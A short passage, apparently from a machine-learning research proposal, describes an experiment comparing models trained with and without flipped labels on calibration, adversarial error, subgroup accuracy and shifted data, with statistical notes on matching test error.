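The experimenters would need to match the two copies' average test error, which they could do by adjusting the noise level or choosing between checkpoints. With 10,000 test questions and an error of about 10 per cent, chance shifts each measured error by about 0.3 percentage points, so a match much closer than that would mean little. They could then compare the copies' error under attack, calibration, and accuracy on small subgroups and shifted data. Measuring calibration again after temperature scaling would show how much of any difference comes from the overall level of confidence.

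A third copy, fine-tuned to fit the original labels exactly, would show how much of any harm comes from interpolation itself and how much from the wrong labels. Repeating the experiment with human errors would test whether results for random flips carry over to ordinary data. The experiment would need enough flipped labels to matter, but few enough that the model fitting them keeps its average accuracy. Llama-2's review scores suggest that such a range may exist, although nobody has shown that the model fitted the noise.
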